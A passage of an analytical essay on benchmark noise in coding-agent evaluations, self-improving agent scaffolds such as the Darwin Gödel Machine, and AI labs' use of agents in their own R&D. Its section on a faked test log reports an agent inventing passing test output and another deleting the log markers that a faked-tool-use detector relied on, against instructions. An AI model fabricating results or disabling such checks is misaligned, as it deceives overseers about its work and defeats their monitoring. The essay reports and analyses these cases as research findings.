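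A product may also score badly for reasons unrelated to programming. On the February issues, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 65.3% in SWE-rebench's own scaffold but 58.4% in Claude Code, which cost more than four times as much per issue. The leaderboard's maintainers note that products like Claude Code sometimes ask a question and wait for an answer, which can end an automated run without a patch.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found an even larger effect. The open model Devstral-2 resolved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified in their own small scaffold and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, the scaffold in which Luo, Jain and colleagues trained DeepSWE.

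They also tested DeepSWE and the model it was trained from, Qwen3-32B, which serves as an independent check of a reinforcement learning result. The table shows average scores in R2E-Gym. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely token. At 0, it should always pick the most likely one.

| Temperature | Qwen3-32B | DeepSWE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended for each model (0.6 and 1.0) | 23.9% | 34.4% | +10.5 |
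| 0 | 22.3% | 19.2% | −3.1 |

In the original report, DeepSWE rose from 23% to 42.2%. The starting score is almost the same here, but the gain is a little over half as large, and it disappears at temperature 0. In the small scaffold that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote, however, DeepSWE still scored higher than the base model at temperature 0, 20.4% to 16.4%. Training evidently improved the model, but the measured gain depends on the scaffold and the temperature, even when both models are tested with the same ones.

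### Why two points may be noise

Bjarnason and colleagues ran every combination of model, scaffold and temperature ten times on all 500 issues, for a total of 60,000 sessions. The highest and lowest scores for the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, because rounding and the way servers group requests can still change a token. Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens in two runs on a Django issue, then continued with "Let me search" in the first and "Let me check" in the second. The first run looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the issue.

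The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. Suppose a group runs its baseline once and its new model once. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of

```
√(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1 points
```

Even if training had no effect, the new model would score at least two points higher in about one in six such comparisons. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a real two-point gain four times out of five takes about nine runs of each model, and that detecting a one-point gain as reliably takes 36.

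Selective reporting makes this worse. SWE-rebench warns against running an agent several times and publishing the best result. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten identical runs will average 2.3 points above the true score. Using the same benchmark to choose the best of several training checkpoints has a similar effect.

The number of attempts affects scores much more than noise does. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE resolved 34.4% of issues on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each issue, it resolved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. A paper that compares its own best-of-several score with another paper's single-attempt score could report a large gain even if the model had not improved.

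### Which gains hold up

The table applies the same calculation to results from earlier sections. The last column divides each gain by 2.1, which assumes that both scores come from single runs. This ratio understates the evidence where researchers averaged several runs.

| Result on SWE-bench Verified | Gain in points | Gain relative to run-to-run noise |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius run, reinforcement learning after imitation | 18.5 | 8.8 |
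| Self-play SWE-RL, before and after | 10.4 | 5.0 |
| SWE-Master, reinforcement learning after imitation | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| *daVinci-Dev*, adding pull requests to the stronger sessions (72 billion parameters) | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Luck in the test runs can't plausibly explain the first two gains. The gain for SWE-Master is probably real, particularly since the smaller model in that project gained 5.8 points from the same kind of training. The *daVinci-Dev* gain could easily be noise. Each of the four gains is the difference between models within one project, so most faults in the benchmark affect both scores. The column doesn't cover luck in training itself. Researchers could measure that only by repeating the whole training run, which few can afford.

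Scores from different papers are much weaker evidence, partly because the set of issues varies. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI tests on 484 of the 500 issues because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. A model that resolves 80% of 477 issues would score 76.3% if the missing 23 counted as failures. Scores for the same model can also differ. DeepSWE's reported score is 42.2%, but it scored 34.4% when Bjarnason and colleagues ran it themselves. That 7.8-point difference is larger than the 7.3-point gap between DeepSWE's reported score and SERA's 49.5%.

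## Agents that rewrite their own tools and instructions

The scaffold can affect a score almost as much as the model does. It is ordinary code in a repository, so a coding agent can work on it much as it works on Django. Somebody describes a shortcoming, the agent writes a patch, and a program runs the patched agent on a set of issues. If the new version does well, it can make the next change. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

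### Proof and experiment

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Nobody can supply such a proof for a real coding agent, because whether a new test-running tool helps depends on how the particular language model responds to it. A tool that suits one setup may hinder the agent in another.

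In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with an experiment. They make the change and score the new agent. This is feasible but provides much weaker evidence than a proof. A score on a few dozen issues is noisy and measures only the immediate effect, but a change that lowers the score now may make later improvements possible. They therefore keep almost every version that still works, not only the best.

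### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The first agent is deliberately simple. It consists of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a shell and an editor that can only show or overwrite whole files. This agent is the first entry in an archive, and each round produces one new candidate for the archive.

A round begins with the choice of a parent. Let α be an agent's benchmark score and n the number of its children that can still edit code. The agent's weight is

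```
w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10·(α − 0.5)))  ×  1 / (1 + n)
```

and its chance of becoming the parent is its share of the archive's total weight. An agent that scores 50% and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times the 0.047 of a childless agent that scores 20%. After nine working children its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are almost equally likely. Weak agents therefore always keep some chance.

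A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the log of the parent's failed attempt to resolve an issue. It picks one general improvement and writes it up as a GitHub issue about the parent's code. The parent resolves that issue in its own repository, which produces the child.

Each child is tested in stages to save money. It first attempts ten issues, all from Django, to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it gets 50 more, half from Django and half from the documentation generator Sphinx. A child that resolves more than 40% of these 60 and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140, which include the username bug. Any child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

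One successful child replaced the editor's overwrite command with one that swaps an exact piece of text for another. The new command returns an error if the old text is missing or occurs more than once, so the agent can't silently change the wrong place. Later children made several attempts at each issue, considered earlier attempts when making new ones, and had a model choose the best. Human designers had already used most of these ideas.

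### Scores, ablations and cost

After 80 rounds, the best agent resolved 50.0% of the SWE-bench Verified issues it was tested on, up from 20.0%. Zhang and colleagues also ran the method on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. With OpenAI's o3-mini attempting the tasks, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The Polyglot run shows how much a small test set can overstate the selected agent's improvement. The score rose by 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, on the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark, which includes those 50, it rose by 16.5 points, nearly a third less. No similar check exists for the SWE-bench result, because the tasks used to measure the final agent also helped to select it. Part of the SWE-bench gain also comes from making several attempts per issue, which uses more compute each time the agent runs.

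Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the method:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive matters most. Without it, one bad change handicaps everything that follows, and the Polyglot score never rose above where it started.

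The third row tests recursive self-improvement by having the original agent, with its clumsy editor, make all the changes, so improved children never modify agents themselves. This version still gained 19 of the full method's 30 points on SWE-bench, so self-editing appears to add the other 11. With the full method, 51.3% of children could edit code, against 32.5% in this version, as one would expect if improved agents are better at changing agents.

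But the budgets were unequal. The full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs without self-editing and without the archive cost about $10,000 each. Testing an agent on 60 issues costs about $350. The percentages above correspond to roughly 41 and 26 working children, so testing them would have cost about $14,000 and $9,000. The full method therefore had more candidates to choose from. A fairer test would have given the fixed modifier the same budget. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full method three times on Polyglot, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they report no repeats for SWE-bench.

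### A faked test log and a deleted marker

When its context grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. In one Django session, it made up a log showing six passing tests. The paper calls this hallucination, while *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, calls it reward hacking. "Hallucination" fits better because hidden tests determine the score, so the fake log did not raise it.

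Zhang and colleagues then asked the system to stop its agents from faking tool use, and scored each new agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided this. The agent's code wrote special markers into the log whenever it really used a tool, so the detector treated any markers in the model's own text as a sign of a faked call. One agent scored 1.67 without bypassing the detector. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes because it had stopped writing the markers, against explicit instructions. The model could still invent tool calls, but the detector could no longer identify them.

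The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and they report that such gaming was more frequent when the agent could see it. But the markers were in code that the agent could edit. The researchers caught the trick by reading the change in the archive.

The diagnosis step could also leak information about the hidden tests into the scaffold, because the prompt for o1 includes those tests for the failed issue. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes by hand and found no hard-coded solutions. Results on other benchmarks and models also suggest that memorized answers are not the main source of the gain.

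### Choosing parents by their descendants

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, had described a simpler loop a month earlier. The best agent so far makes every change, and "best" includes speed and price:

```
U = 0.5·score + 0.25·(1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25·(1 − min(1, time/300 s))
```

An agent that times out gets half of this. The weights heavily reward low cost and speed. An agent that failed every task instantly and for free would get 0.5, the same as one that solved every task but barely stayed within the cost and time limits.

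The agent's score on 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53% over 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000. The score fell from 47% in round 9 to 27% in round 13, then rose to 53% in round 14. The README, copied on Ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent* page, lists variation between runs as an open problem, because early features often influence later ones.

Another of their tests comes directly from software-evolution data. The agent gets a file as it stood at one commit and must edit it to match the next commit, and is scored on how close it comes. Its score rose from 82% to 91%, helped by editing tools the agent wrote for itself.

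Both systems assume that an agent good at fixing bugs is also good at improving agents. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by comparing each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants. On 60 SWE-bench issues, the correlation was only 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores and 0.44 for those of Robeyns and colleagues.

Their alternative judges an agent by its whole line, pooling the results of the agent and all its descendants:

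```
estimate = tests passed by the line / tests taken by the line
```

Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks, and its two children solve 8 and 7. Agent B solves 9, but its children solve 12 and 13. Including the parent, A's line has 27 successes in 60 attempts and B's has 34, so the method is more likely to choose B as the next parent, although A itself scored higher. The choice is partly random, but becomes less so as the budget runs out. The method tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop spending money on a bad one early.

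This estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with the best descendant's score when agents with more tests were given more weight. When all agents had equal weight, the correlation was 0.51, compared with 0.41 and 0.44 for the older methods, so the advantage on these issues depends a good deal on the weighting. On Polyglot, the advantage was large under both weightings.

Wang and colleagues also prove that knowing exactly how well an agent's descendants would perform is enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes, among other things, that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that finding proofs uses no resources. This result supports judging agents by their descendants, but the guarantee doesn't apply to their program, which can only roughly estimate how well those descendants will perform.

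| Method | Model attempting the issues | Issues | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robeyns and colleagues | Mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50 | 17% | 53% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Up to 200 | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Robeyns and colleagues' method, rerun | GPT-5 mini | 60 | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, rerun | GPT-5 mini | 60 | 40.0% | 53.3% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | GPT-5 mini | 60 | 40.0% | 56.7% |
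| Huxley-Gödel Machine, longer run | GPT-5 mini | 500 | 53.2% | 61.4% |

The new method beats the Darwin Gödel Machine by two issues out of 60, or about 3 percentage points. If the run-to-run noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on 500 issues scales as usual with sample size, a score on 60 issues has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so this lead is weak evidence that the new method is better. The saving in computation, from 1,231 CPU-hours to 517, is more convincing, though some of it comes from running tests and changes in parallel. The rerun of Robeyns and colleagues' method failed before using half its budget.

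Gains shrink as the starting point improves, from 30 points or more to between 10 and 17, and then to 8. The models and issue sets differ, but this is what one would expect if much of the early gain came from fixing a deliberately primitive scaffold.

"Human-level" agent development in the paper's title refers to the level of people who design scaffolds, not of programmers. On 207 issues from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that the search had not used, the evolved agent with GPT-5 scored 48.8%. The best officially checked hand-designed system, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 48.3%, one issue fewer. When both scaffolds used GPT-5 mini, the difference was again one issue, though the evolved agent solved about 11 more issues than its own starting version.

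### Tools made during the task, and agents that share

*Live-SWE-agent* (2025) starts with only a shell and writes its own tools while it works on an issue. According to the paper, it outperforms the best hand-designed agents on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The tools it writes can suit the repository at hand, but the agent starts using them without first testing them on a benchmark. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general trade-off, in which adopting a change early uses fresh feedback but may rest on incomplete evidence.

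In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each parent learns from its own logs, so a useful discovery on one branch doesn't reach the others. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes a group of agents the unit of evolution and lets its members reuse each other's experience. The paper reports substantially better results from the same number of agents. It also reports faster recovery from scaffold bugs, because working agents can guide the repair of broken ones.

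All these agents still improve by a procedure that people wrote. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent can't edit the archive rules, the formula for choosing parents or the prompt that produces its next assignment. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed because evolving them too could take far more computation. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends their system so that an agent can also modify how it proposes and applies changes to itself. This comes closer to recursive self-improvement, because an agent could get better at changing agents without first getting better at fixing bugs.

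### Written lessons from a project's commits

An agent can also update what it knows about a particular project by studying the project's history. METR's maintainers rejected some patches that passed the tests but ignored the project's conventions, which past commits can show. *Learning to Commit* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has an agent study these commits before it works on new ones. For each commit, the agent first attempts the change without seeing the developers' version. It then compares the two patches and records what it missed in a document of lessons, such as which internal functions to reuse or where certain code belongs. SWE-RL turns the difference between patches into a number used to adjust the model's weights, whereas this method turns it into text that a person can read and correct.

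One experiment used Claude Opus 4.6 and lessons drawn from commits in a single internal repository. Of 2,738 commits, 24 were selected to learn from and seven later ones were used as test tasks. The lessons were built in four ways, for example by studying the commits one after another or in parallel.

The main measure was file overlap, the number of files that both the agent and the developers changed divided by the number that either changed. Averaged over four comparisons, the agent scored 78% with the lessons and 68% without them. The largest gain, from 61% to 80%, occurred in the comparison where the agent without lessons scored lowest. Its scores ranged from 61% to 72% across the four comparisons, although only chance should make them differ.

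In one test task, the lessons led the agent to the right module for a concurrency bug, while the agent without them edited an unrelated file. Two language models judged the patches, with mixed results. In the comparison that Li and colleagues break down by criterion, the patches written with lessons were judged closer to the developers' logic and less redundant. They did worse on code style, which the lessons were partly meant to teach, winning 27% of the judgments and losing 38%, with the rest tied. The results don't include test pass rates, so they don't show whether the lessons helped the agent write working code. With only seven tasks, the other differences are tentative too.

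### Scaffold changes beside weight training

A scaffold developed with one model can also improve the performance of a newer one. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model that was not used in the search, the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent scored 19.0% on 200 SWE-bench issues and its best agent scored 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. Trained weights are specific to one model, so developers have to repeat the training when a stronger model appears.

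Transfer was much weaker for the agent that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet it scored 33.3%, compared with 32.0% for the initial agent using the same model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet the gain was 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence of generality, but gains this small could be noise. Changing the model had a larger effect than 80 rounds of changes to the scaffold. The initial agent scored 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the best evolved agent scored 30.7% with o3-mini.

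Robeyns and colleagues reached this limit on mathematics and science questions. o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79% on the two tests, but the first version of their agent, which could pass questions to o3-mini, averaged only 76%, and further rounds improved it little. They suspect that added instructions on how to reason can interrupt a model that has already learned to reason by itself.

Scaffold search can cost as much as training. The Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 is about what DeepSWE's training would cost at SERA's implied price. Scaffold search does work with commercial models whose weights outsiders can't change. But extra attempts and longer prompts cost money on every later task, whereas behavior learned in training doesn't have to be specified in the prompt.

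Scaffold changes are also easier to inspect and undo than changes to a model's weights. A developer can read the patch that introduced the new editor and revert it, and Zhang and colleagues could trace the missing markers to a particular change. Nobody can identify which part of the weights one bug fix altered. Zhou and colleagues rank the parts of an agent that can be changed by depth, from memory and tools through the control loop to the weights. They argue that deeper changes affect more decisions and are harder to attribute or reverse, and they find that practical products favour shallower changes. Even readable code can become hard to follow after many rounds, though, and later changes may depend on the one a developer wants to remove.

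Rewriting an agent's scaffold can be combined with training its model. Zhou and colleagues list "harness co-evolution" among the ways of updating a model, and Zhang and colleagues suggest letting an agent rewrite its own training script. Socratic-SWE already combines written notes with weight training, but it uses the notes to choose which bugs to plant, so its results don't show what a better scaffold adds to a better model.

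Measuring how the gains from training and from a new scaffold combine requires scoring both the old model and the trained model on fresh issues, each in the old scaffold and the new one. The gains may overlap, for example if training and a new editor both fix the same editing mistakes. They could also conflict, because a model trained in one scaffold may have learned habits that work less well with different tools. The Qwen Team found that training transfers poorly between scaffolds, which makes conflict a real possibility and gives a reason to retrain the model after its tools change.

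## Coding agents at work on their own successors

Retraining a model is also software work. It requires writing training code, building containers and finding out why runs crash, and coding agents now do much of this at the largest AI companies. If they do it well, they produce a better model, which can then work on the next one.

A coding agent's work on its successor isn't automatically recursive self-improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a way to measure the difference. A system produces a recursive gain if it helps make a successor that can achieve a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Such gains must continue along a whole sequence of systems. An agent could write nearly all of a company's code without meeting this criterion if each new model still took as much effort to improve as the last.

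### What people still decide

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (2026), divides the company's history into stages. The last column below is partly inferred from their descriptions.

| Stage | What the model does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, 2023–2025 | Writes short snippets, which people copy into their editors | What to write, where it goes, how to test it |
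| Coding agents, 2025–2026 | Writes and edits whole files | Which task to assign, whether to accept the result |
| Autonomous agents, 2026 | Runs code and delegates hours of work to other agents | Which problems matter, which results to trust, when to abandon an approach |
| Closed loop, hypothetical | Designs and trains its successor | Mostly oversight and checking |

The third stage goes well beyond fixing a reported bug. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a goal, access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude found its own method, testing one setting at a time. It traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours, when a person would normally have needed two or three days.

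Choosing the goal remains mostly human work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's agents by type of research activity, and high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of it. People at OpenAI set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

### Anthropic's figures

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its production code, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers this a conservative count, because its attribution system has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automated tools. The company's leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but that figure also counts scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that an earlier 90% claim held for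 a minority of teams, while the company average was then nearer 50%.

The typical engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median answer was that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

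In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so Claude collaborated on at least 64% of it.

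Anthropic's own models rated the work, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges problems including the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The 26% figure also describes how people and agents divide the work, not how much faster it goes, and a task can move from AL3 to AL4 because a supervisor has become less strict.

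### Optimizing code and choosing experiments

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much waste the starting code contains and should not be read as a real-world training speed-up. The results are therefore more informative as a comparison between models.

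The Decoder reports that METR ran a harder version using the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In that contest, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR gave each of six models a highly optimized entry and up to $10,000, and the models made only small contributions. METR estimated that human contributors needed roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500, for each further 1% improvement, with most of that time spent on ideas that failed.

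The two results fit the analogy in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) of a robot that can clear a tree's low branches very quickly but finds little fruit on a tree that people have already picked over. Code with a lot of waste has many easy improvements left to make. The code behind a frontier model probably has fewer, since well-paid engineers work on it every day.

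Evidence on research judgment is more mixed. Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of the previous November. But on 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. An agent that replaced every human decision would therefore often overrule good ones.

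Agents do better when the goal is fixed. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computation, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

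### OpenAI's research intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that people can give clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The supporting figures mostly measure how much people use the agents. By mid-August, the median member of the research organisation used more than $600 of model output a day at public prices, and the agents together ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the second figure as the amount of work handed to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. An agent's running time counts equally towards that figure whether or not it solves the problem.

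OpenAI also reports that success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An automatic classifier made these judgments, and the analysis leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The company also reports more experiments per researcher than ever, but its computing power grew over the same period, so agents can't explain the whole increase.

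### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Suppose one improvement to a training method takes 100 days: 40 to write code, 20 to review it, and 40 to run experiments and decide what to try next. If agents write the code eight times as fast, coding takes 5 days and the whole project takes 65, so progress is about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 60 days.

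If the agents also write twice as much code for the same improvement, and people need twice as long to review it, the project takes 5 + 40 + 40 = 85 days. The company merges about 2.4 times as many lines per day as before, but its models improve less than 1.2 times as fast.

The steps that haven't become faster limit the speed of the whole process, an effect known as Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. Experiments may be a harder one to remove, because agents can prepare more of them but each still needs chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

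### How strong the feedback would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it in incompatible ways. According to a METR note (2026) by two of them, some writers apply it to any feedback from a model's capabilities to its improvement, and others only to growth that has become fully autonomous or faster than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues instead study self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed.

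The loop has three links. Research raises algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less computation to reach a given level of capability. Greater efficiency produces a more capable model. The more capable model adds to research effort. Acceleration sustains itself if

```
(efficiency gained from research effort)
  × (research effort gained from capability)
  × (capability gained from efficiency)  >  1
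```

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. Cunningham and colleagues set the first factor at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate the third factor at 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index.

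The second factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. The paper expresses this as 15% more research productivity per index point. Because the calculation uses logarithms, the ordinary percentage increase is closer to 17%.

The actual figure is based on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and a rise of 16 index points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The next table shows how this difference would matter if a development cycle began with a 10% gain in efficiency. It assumes that staff and computation stay fixed and that each unit of research effort always adds the same absolute amount of efficiency, which is consistent with a first factor of 1.

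| Productivity gain per index point | First cycle's improvement | Once efficiency has doubled | Once it has quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 10% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| 17% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 10% | 13.7% | 18.7% |

At 9%, AI still helps improve the models, but each cycle brings a smaller percentage gain unless the company adds people or chips. At 25%, the percentage gains grow even if the company adds neither.

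### How far to trust the 9%

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value below 9%. The calculation also combines a survey about Mythos Preview with a different model's index score.

However, the 9% may understate the current gain per point, because it is an average over more than a year and, according to the paper, the effect is probably growing. If productivity rose by a factor of only 1.1 over the first eight points and 3.6 over the next eight, the total would still be about fourfold, but the recent gain would be 17% per point, roughly at the threshold. This is plausible because studies from early 2025 didn't show conclusively that AI made engineers faster at all.

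The first factor matters just as much. The calibration assumes that efficiency grows threefold a year, but the paper also lists an estimate of tenfold across all stages of development. If research inputs still only tripled, the first factor would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to just under 8% per point, so the present loop would already pass it. But research inputs may be growing faster as well. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The METR note calls the calibration "very loose" and says that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. I would treat the 9% as a reason to doubt that the loop was self-sustaining through mid-2026, but as almost no guide to whether it will be in 2027.

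An acceleration could also begin and then stop. If training consists of two equally expensive processes and agents can improve only one, they can at most halve the total cost. Some components also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect agents to help most where checking an answer takes few resources, as in speeding up code, and less where it takes more, as in designing a new model architecture.

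The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow skills that improve algorithms, and these could advance rapidly while skills that matter in the rest of the economy lag behind. Some algorithmic advances also help only in large training runs, so a sudden increase in good ideas might do little until a company buys more chips. Revenue from better models can fund those chips, which adds a slower loop through the economy to the one inside the laboratory.

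### Is progress already accelerating?

Senior figures at both companies take the possibility seriously enough to ask for a slowdown. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the new dangers of faster progress and called for a voluntary slowdown by companies and mandatory safety rules. In an essay on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow its work. Favaro and Clark argue that good judgment about what to research may matter less than sceptics suppose, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and agents are now good at that.

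After the release of Mythos Preview, Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not enough to explain how good that model was. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's report doesn't separate the contribution of AI-assisted research from those of computation, data and human-led work. This matters because a company that buys more chips and hires more people will improve its models faster even if its agents contribute nothing.

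METR has since tried to separate them in a review published in November 2026, after more than two months of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR used Anthropic's own benchmark index to estimate that capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's overall range, which allows for more kinds of error, is 1.3 to 3. Growth in computation did not explain the speed-up, and METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty.

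This is the best public evidence of an acceleration so far, but outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the removal. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the general improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

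The review also shows how far individual and overall speed can differ. In informal polls in October, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. If half of all work became 12 times as fast and the other half were unchanged, overall work would be about 1.8 times as fast, close to METR's estimate.

A doubling of speed does not show whether the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic's supply of chips was also growing throughout the period, and METR found that Anthropic's researchers mainly used the models as assistants. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could by default accelerate further. Under the economic model, a loop too weak to sustain itself still speeds up progress while the other inputs keep growing.

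### Where repository training enters the loop

Training on software-evolution data could strengthen the link from capability to research effort, because a better coding agent can build more environments, repair data pipelines and write training code. Work on data and environments may matter more than its place in the workflow suggests. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, and note that AI systems could help design future reinforcement learning environments. Agents that turn old pull requests into tasks already do a simple version of this design work.

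The training also favours skill at reaching goals that someone else has set, because test suites reward agents for doing so. The laboratories' figures show agents performing best on this kind of work. Test suites do not measure whether an experiment is worth running. More practice on repositories may therefore speed up engineering quickly, leaving the choice of research direction as a growing share of the remaining work.

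Researchers have measured several steps in this process separately. Chen and colleagues, for instance, trained a model to build environments and counted how many worked. METR's 80% figure combines all uses of AI at Anthropic, from debugging to data analysis. But no public experiment appears to isolate how much a better coding agent improves its successor through the environments and training code it produces.

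Researchers could run such an experiment on a small scale by having an older and a newer agent each build a set of training tasks from the same pull requests with the same budget, then training a copy of the same model on each set. Comparing the copies' resolve rates on fresh issues would show whether the newer agent had made better training material. To test for a recursive gain, the researchers would then have each copy build the next set of tasks, and compare how many usable tasks each produced for the same money and how much training on each set improved a third model.

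## When agents cheat their tests or leave the sandbox

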